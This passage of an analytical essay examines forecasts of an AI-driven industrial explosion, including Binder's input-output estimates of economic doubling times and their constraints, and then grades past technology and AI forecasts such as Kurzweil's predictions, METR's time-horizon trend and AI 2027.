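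To estimate where growth would stop, Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. At 100 watts each, about what a human body uses, that is enough for 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoids people have made so far. Extending the learning curves that far gives a final doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve. The last result is absurd, which is a good reason not to extend any of these curves across 30 doublings.

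Davidson and Hadshar prefer to use biology to estimate the maximum speed at which machines could replicate. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so physical law evidently allows a complicated object with a brain to be copied that fast. But flies eat sugar and yeast and rats eat grain, so both start from material that other organisms have made rather than from rock. They also can't make industrial parts such as ball bearings. Davidson and Hadshar accept that flies may be too limited to rebuild an economy, but the comparison with rats has much the same problem.

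### Growth rates from input-output tables

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. His estimate agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but they thank Binder for suggesting their manufacturing calculation, so the two estimates are not independent.

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting cover its electricity, ore and machining. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables are for 2017. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they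 wear out.

With only one industry, the calculation would take a few lines. Suppose that producing $100 of goods a year uses up $50 of those goods as materials and requires $70 of equipment, of which $7 wears out. The remaining $43 can become new equipment. The stock therefore grows at 43/70, or 0.61 a year, and doubles in 1.1 years. (These numbers are invented, but the answer matches Binder's for free labour at today's working hours.)

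The full calculation, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of essays, covers 398 industries. In simplified notation it solves

x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where x lists the output of each industry. Ax is the material they use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Von Neumann showed how to find the highest g that all the industries can sustain together. In the American economy that grows fastest, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction almost 20%, compared with 5%.

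Binder's equation does not include human labour, which he replaces with robots that cost $30,000 each and with data centres, whose cost he bases on an estimate of the human brain's computing power. He assumes 2017 production methods, no foreign trade, and no new inventions apart from the AI and robots that make full automation possible. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production would sharply raise growth even if research were not automated.

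The table gives Binder's doubling times in years as he adds one complication after another.

| Added assumption | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers have a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

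So the "roughly every year" figure applies to an economy that produces almost nothing for people to consume. The last row is a better guide to an economy with people in it, though Binder expects competing companies and countries to reinvest more than that row assumes.

His article also claims that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would not significantly affect growth. In his own series, that increase lengthens the doubling time of plants running day and night from 11 to 18 months. Computing could be the larger risk, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain span four orders of magnitude.

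The results don't depend much on using American data. The doubling time with free labour was between 1.0 and 1.8 years for most of the other 17 rich countries Binder checked. This is good evidence about the equipment modern industry uses, but it is not evidence that AI can run that equipment.

### Starting from today's economy

No country has the mix of industries that grows fastest, so the first doubling would take longer. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder holds consumption at its present level and calculates how quickly each industry could expand. Machinery doubles within months because the economy makes so little of it now. Electricity and other utilities take longest. With realistic saving and construction times, they need four to five years for the first doubling and two or three more for the second. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year,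 and if plants run day and night, it reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Other parts of the series are more speculative. Binder estimates that output could double every four to eight months if engineers redesigned production for cheap robot labour. Factories would no longer need offices or vehicles with driver's cabs, and some industries could go back to older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed many more workers than a 2017 mill but needed less machinery per ton of steel, so it is the better design when labour is cheap and machinery is scarce. He takes these methods from historical tables, but combining them into one economy requires a good deal of judgement.

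Binder's estimate for advanced energy technology is exploratory engineering in Drexler's sense. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* he defines the energy payback time as the time a power system needs to produce the energy it took to build. The growth rate of an economy that runs on such a system cannot exceed 1 divided by that time. He designs a solar grid, with storage and thousand-kilometre power lines, that has to last only one year, and finds a payback time of about ten days. When he includes the factories that make the parts and the delays in building them, he finds that the grid's capacity could double every 16 days. This limit covers only energy. He thinks chips, robots and vehicles might take longer, but he has no comparable calculation for them.

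The person who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses "show an industrial explosion is possible, but say very little about its likelihood". The comment is fair. The tables can show how fast automated factories could multiply once they exist, but Binder writes that such factories "do not yet exist".

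### The last five per cent

A system that lacks a few of its own parts may look almost self-replicating, but its growth is limited by what it can import:

mass built = mass imported / (1 − closure).

If a lunar factory has to import 5% of its mass, each ton of imports allows it to build at most 20 tons. Suppose a 100-ton factory copies itself, and the number of factories doubles every year for ten years. The 1,023 copies need 5,115 tons of imports, half of them in the last year. If rockets can deliver only 50 tons a year, that is enough for ten new factories a year, and growth becomes linear however fast the factories work.

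Designers have tried to avoid this by raising closure gradually. Fabbaloo's *3D Printing the Key to the Solar System* (2016) quotes researchers who would start with machines that can't copy themselves and have each generation make more of the next one's parts. A volunteer group updating the NASA design aimed for 99% closure by weight before starting on the last 1%, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. That would allow 100 tons of factory for each ton of imports. But weight is a poor guide to difficulty, and the last 1% would probably include the computer chips.

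The world economy already makes all its own parts, so workers are the only input it can't manufacture. Binder considers a case where AI can't do one task in 20. People freed from the other 19 could take over the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. Twenty-fold growth takes 4.3 doublings, so his fastest and slowest growth estimates for plants running day and night would give engineers between about four and nine years to do this.

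The reply works best if almost anyone can do the remaining tasks. If they include repairing the machines that make chips, a redundant lorry driver would need time to retrain before being much help. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, are more pessimistic. They argue that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them, would restrain growth even as AI automated more of the economy.

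Chip production could also limit growth. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that it is so complex and slow to expand that it might become the bottleneck after a few doublings, even with unlimited spending. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the equipment needed and that companies could compensate for long delays by building more plants at once, but added that he had not studied the question in detail. His tables might not reveal such a bottleneck, because they measure the cost of an industry's equipment, not how difficult it is to make more of it.

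### Materials, energy and building time

In *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, the think tank FAI objects to growth models in which output rises in proportion to capital without diminishing returns. Binder's equation has this property, since doubling every input doubles every output. The equation holds only as long as the economy can double every input, including ore and fuel.

Binder worries most about copper. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper. By the time the economy was ten times its present size, they would be digging ore of about 0.15%, and he estimates that mining a ton of copper would take 3.3 times as much equipment. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract it jumps at least a hundredfold. But aluminium, which is plentiful, can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Mining is also a small part of the economy, so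 the higher costs he expects over the first several doublings would reduce the annual growth rate by only about 0.02.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages of materials have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. That record comes from economies that took decades to double. If output doubled every year, industry would have about three years to adapt to a tenfold increase in demand, but a new mine often takes more than ten years to open.

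Energy is a more serious constraint. Binder calculates that making the equipment for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If the economy switched to solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the prices expected for 2030, its doubling time would be 1.5 years before allowing for construction or consumption. The table above gives only 1.0 years at that stage, so its allowance for expensive fuel looks too small. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of storage was not nearly enough.

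Construction time matters more the faster an economy grows. In a simple model from *The AI Industrial Explosion*,

g = a·e^(−gL),

where a is how much new equipment a unit of equipment makes in a year and L is the delay before it starts work. With a delay of six months, raising a from 1 to 10 raises growth only from 0.70 to 2.65 a year. Better machines therefore help less and less unless builders also get faster. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With an average delay of two years for buildings, Binder's doubling time for plants running day and night rises from 0.9 years to 1.4. That is a big change, but it still leaves growth far faster than anything today's economists forecast.

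### Permission and customers

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and if the United States banned them, China might not. Allowing them would make a country so much richer within a few years that "someone would say yes".

This assumes that the country that says yes can get the equipment. Only the Dutch firm ASML currently sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments acting together could delay everyone else. This would be harder if robots could run on older chips, or once several countries had complete supply chains of their own. Binder's argument is therefore stronger for the long run than for the first few years, but a forecast with specific dates has to be right about those early years.

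There may also be too few customers. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be "buying a car every other day". Binder's article answers this for the first few doublings, since giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, growth would need some other purpose. Another reader suggested arms races, or projects to remake the world for an ideology or a religion, which could absorb unlimited spending. The first reader replied that these were very specific scenarios, not the normal extension of today's economics. A forecast beyond three or four doublings therefore depends on a guess about what governments or AI systems will want.

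### The fastest industrial growth on record

Some individual products have multiplied as fast as these forecasts require. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. American factories built about 12,800 aircraft in 1940 and 85,900 in 1943, doubling output every 13 months.

Whole industrial economies have grown much more slowly. American industrial production took four years to slightly more than double, from 1939 to 1943, even though the country began with idle factories and millions of unemployed people. China's electricity generation tripled between 2000 and 2010, doubling about every six years. Binder projects that utilities will take four to five years to double the first time, which is close to these rates, but a second doubling within two or three years would be unprecedented.

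Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, an earlier report by Davidson, lists the lack of precedent among the objections to a forecast of 30% annual growth. Davidson answers that growth has sped up before, and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase. Binder answers more specifically that past economies could not manufacture workers. The war gives some support to this, since American industry was short of labour by 1943 and production soon levelled off.

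The aircraft figures are weaker evidence than they look. Car makers stopped civilian production in early 1942 and converted their plants to war work, and the aircraft industry drew its aluminium, machine tools and workers from the rest of the country. A self-replicating economy would have to double its smelters, toolmakers and power stations at the same time as its aircraft.

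## Checking extrapolations against what happened

Nobody can check a forecast about self-replicating factories yet, but the dates set for many older predictions about computers and AI have passed. People disagree widely about how accurate those predictions were. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil put the accuracy of his predictions for 2009 at 86%, while other graders have scored them between 7% and 42%. Much of the difference comes from the scoring methods.

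### Scoring a forecast fairly

A forecast needs a date and a measurable claim before it can be checked. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for Coefficient Giving, includes old forecasts that meet this standard and others that don't. A 1972 forecast put the carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, slightly above the true figure of about 370. A 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but none could hold a sensible conversation, so a grader could call that forecast either true or false.

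When a forecast gives a number or a date, the size of the error matters more than whether the forecast was right or wrong. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which it must pass for a human in conversation. If one first passes in 2033, Kurzweil loses the bet, but he argues that his forecast would still have been much closer than those of critics who expected it to take centuries. That's reasonable, and measuring errors in years would give him credit for being closer. But he should have said in advance how late a forecast could be and still count as close, and the same allowance should apply to his rivals.

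Forecasters should also give probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they gave each one a 50% chance, and badly if they gave each one 90%. The usual measure is the Brier score,

(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster therefore gains nothing on average by sounding more certain than they are.

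In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel of eight experts later rated each forecast on a five-point scale and judged about 45% accurate. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) concludes from the book's wording that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90–95% to come true. If they gave each forecast a 92% chance, their average Brier score would be 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Even at 65% each, their score would be 0.29.

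The list may still have been impressive. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same innovations, so there is no way to tell how hard they were to foresee. Judging a forecast requires comparing it with a simple alternative, such as "nothing will change", "the old trend will continue" or a poll of informed people. Without that comparison, a cautious forecaster can look brilliant. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded well-known predictors, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's unlikely predictions.

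In 1990 Kurzweil made his most admired early prediction, that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases early in the next century. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that France had been giving telephone customers free terminals since 1981. By 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and chat with strangers. A simple forecast that other countries would catch up with France would have done nearly as well as Kurzweil's.

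The grader should decide what counts as a single claim before grading, and then count every claim. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer grader marked the first half false and the second half true, so the prediction scores 50% even though its only interesting part was wrong. Related claims cause a similar problem. If ten predictions all depend on chips getting faster, they will probably succeed or fail together, so ten successes are little better evidence than one.

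Someone other than the forecaster should grade the predictions. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, some running to 2050, and promised to review them every year. He graded his own predictions in the first review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), but readers could check his grades against the dates.

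### Ten years or more ahead

Muehlhauser wanted to know how accurate forecasts are when they look at least ten years ahead. He found several studies of old forecasts, but all of them suffered from vague claims, missing probabilities or a lack of rival forecasts for comparison. He then commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier work had been unusually transparent, but its results were also hard to learn from. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range forecasting exercises had ever gone back to check how accurate the forecasts were.

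The best-designed research, by Philip Tetlock, mostly covers shorter periods. In his largest tournament, most questions were about events one to six months ahead. In his earlier study of political experts, the "long-term" results published in 2005 mostly covered three to five years. He has since published results for up to 25 years, but on slow political changes such as the spread of nuclear weapons. The tests on 53 technologies reach 20 years ahead and include a simple rival method for comparison, but they cover only costs. For AGI, Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. So nobody can defend a forecast of superintelligence in 2036 by citing a known success rate for similar forecasts.

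### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Unlike most long-range forecasters, Kurzweil made many dated predictions from a single theory. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted what life would be like in 2009 and 2019, and several groups have since graded his predictions.

| Predictions for | Grader | Claims counted | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
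| 2009 | Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | A second group of volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% |

"Right" includes claims that Kurzweil called "essentially correct" or that volunteers called "weakly true", and "wrong" includes "weakly false". The remaining claims were partly correct or impossible to decide. The volunteers' percentages are shares of all their judgements, because several volunteers could grade the same claim. The 2009 results come from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, and the 2019 breakdown comes from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. Luu's 7% is for a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia.

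Kurzweil complained that critics pick out a few failures and ignore the rest. That's fair to say of some critics, but Armstrong had volunteers grade the whole set. The disagreement is mostly about what the words in the predictions mean. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translated speech. No such product was on sale in June 2009, but several apps had come out by December, and he counted that as common use. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this "essentially correct" by counting the printer on the desk and the separate processors inside each device.

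The volunteers may have been somewhat harsh. One commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that a grader who misunderstands a specific prediction will usually mark it false, and another might not have heard of a new product that made a prediction true. But such mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own predictions.

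Kurzweil's theory is about computing power, so it makes sense to score his hardware predictions separately. Those for 2009 were good. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform about a trillion calculations per second, and by then a graphics card costing around $500 had roughly that peak speed. He also expected supercomputers to reach 20 quadrillion calculations per second. The fastest at the end of 2009 ran at less than 2 quadrillion, and IBM's 20-quadrillion machine started running in 2012, about three years late.

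Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 about what machines would do were less accurate. He expected people to create most text by dictation and spoken-language interfaces to be ubiquitous. He marked both predictions "partially correct", but conceded that dictation did not produce most text and that the interfaces were not ubiquitous, which were the testable parts of the claims.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were more accurate on hardware than on software, but the reverse was true of his predictions for 2019. He predicted that in 2019, $4,000 in 1999 dollars would buy 20 quadrillion calculations per second. That is 5,000 times as much computing power per dollar as he predicted for 2009, or a doubling every ten months. The actual improvement was closer to tenfold, and a computer at that price was several hundred times slower than he had predicted.

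Luu blames this on looking at the shape of a curve without asking what caused it. Kurzweil believed that the growth of computing was speeding up. Luu says that teachers at the time were already telling undergraduates that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the same gains in speed.

Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps became good enough for ordinary use shortly before 2019. A commenter on Armstrong's results argued that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. If that's right, the lack of the hardware he predicted held software back less than his theory implies. His worst failures were about daily life. All the volunteers marked the same five predictions for 2019 false, including one that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available.

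### One year of METR's trend

AI time horizons allow a more exact test. METR's original study, published in March 2025, gave a doubling time of 207 days. The leading system was then Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. If D is the doubling time in days, the forecast for t days later is

60 × 2^(t/D) minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. A doubling time of 207 days gives 1.67 doublings and a horizon of about 190 minutes. A doubling time of 89 days, METR's later figure for systems since 2024, gives 3.89 doublings and a horizon of about 890 minutes. METR measured a horizon of about 719 minutes.

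The next table adds two systems released in between and, for reasons explained below, a forecast with a doubling time of four months. All horizons are in minutes.

| System | Days later | 207-day doubling | 4-month doubling | 89-day doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 | 153 | 215 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 | 284 | 503 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 191 | 430 | 888 | 719 |

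The 207-day forecast was too low each time, by a factor of 3.8, or 1.9 doublings, in the last row. It would not have reached 719 minutes until March 2027, 13 months after Claude Opus 4.6 did. It was still much more accurate than a forecast of no change, which was too low by a factor of 12. The 89-day forecast was only 24% too high in the last row.

The closer fit of the 89-day doubling time is weak evidence that it was the best forecast, because METR published it in January 2026 and had used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to fit it. Only the last row tests it on new data, and then only for the final ten weeks. A fairer alternative to the headline rate was available in March 2025. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* recalls that METR's original study noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, though it had only six data points. For Claude Opus 4.6,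 that range gives 290 to 830 minutes, which includes the result, so a forecaster who had published both rates would have done well. The headline rate alone gave a forecast that was more than a year out.

The test is rougher still because the 207-day rate came from METR's old tasks, while the horizons in the table come from the revised set, which steepened the trend. METR's ranges are also wide. If we start from 106 minutes, the top of the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 207-day forecast gives 338 minutes (5.6 hours), just above the bottom of the range for Claude Opus 4.6. For that forecast to be right, METR would have to have greatly underestimated the first system's horizon and greatly overestimated the second's, which isn't very likely because both systems attempted the same tasks.

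If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was about seven hours, as METR's results imply when the published tasks are excluded, the doubling time over the year was about 120 days. The test therefore gives good reason to reject 207 days for this period, but it can't distinguish between 90 and 120. Commenters on the LessWrong post noticed that at an 80% success rate Claude Opus 4.6 lay close to a straight line through earlier systems, so its jump at the 50% level may have been partly noise.

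METR's original study also extrapolated that AI models would reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. It is too early to check this forecast. If the more recent trend continues, models will reach that horizon in April 2027, about a year and a half before that range begins.

### Experts, scenarios and a sceptic

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on it. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. The best score by that date was 50.3%, about what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

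The forecasts were also too low for a broad test of academic knowledge, at 57% against an actual score of 67.5%. But progress was slightly slower than forecast on a test of whether image-recognition programs could withstand deliberately misleading pictures, where the forecast was 70% and the actual score was 67%.

These results count against the forecasters' judgement more than against extrapolation, since MATH was only a few months old and had no trend to extend. The Forecasting Research Institute has found a similar bias. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave it 2.3%. When it happened, their Brier scores were 0.84 and 0.95, while Yudkowsky's forecast of at least 16% scored 0.71 or better. All of these scores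 are poor, but one surprising event can spoil anyone's score. Stronger evidence came in 2026, when the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events, and found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later grading put the figure nearer 75%. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Dividing those 23 months by 0.65 moves the date to about March 2028, and dividing by 0.75 moves it to about November 2027. This assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the predicted pace, which is doubtful in a scenario where AI speeds up its own development.

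Like Kurzweil, the project graded itself, but its result is easier to believe because it was unfavorable. Kurzweil's 86% is the share of his claims that he judged correct, while the project's 65% is the pace of events relative to its prediction. A scenario could therefore score 65% even if every dated claim in it was wrong.

At least one sceptic has publicly conceded. The 2025 essay *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued that METR's trend line had too few points and, even taken at face value, didn't support superintelligence before 2030. Its author thought human-level AI was more likely between the mid-2030s and 2040. In the comments, the author named evidence that would change this view, including new scientific insights from AI and METR's results holding up. Few people on either side of the argument have said in advance what would change their minds. A note at the top of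 the essay now reads "[EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!]" It doesn't specify which claims were wrong, so it can't be counted as a correction of the dates.

### Which way the errors run

Kurzweil and *AI 2027* were too optimistic, as predictions about technology are often said to be, but the forecasts for MATH, the Olympiad and METR's horizons were not, and neither was the sigmoid that failed within weeks. The cases make somewhat more sense when sorted by what people were predicting.

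Forecasts of inputs such as computing power have been both too high and too low, and their errors tend to grow with time. Bostrom's forecast for supercomputers was good. Kurzweil's was close for 2009 but far too high for 2019. The International Energy Agency's projections of new solar capacity were too low year after year. These forecasts are easy to correct because people can count chips and solar panels every year.

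Most of the recent forecasts of test scores were too low. One reason may be that developers work hard to raise scores on a benchmark once it becomes well known. Another is that scores in the middle of a benchmark's range can rise very quickly, as they did on MATH. Neither reason implies that AI improved as fast on work that nobody was testing.

Forecasts of effects on daily life and work have more often been too early. People have to buy a product, learn to use it and reorganise their work around it, and a graph of computing power doesn't include those steps. The effects can also be hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Newer tools are much better, but a forecaster who relies on users' reports could still score a false prediction as true.

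The errors in past forecasts are a weak basis for correcting the next one, for instance by raising every expert's estimate of a benchmark score. The forecasts that were too low nearly all date from 2021 to 2026 and concern the same few AI companies, so they amount to far fewer independent cases than they seem. Someone who studied Kurzweil's record in 2020 would have learned to expect less than the enthusiasts promised, and would have been badly prepared to forecast scores on the MATH benchmark a year later.
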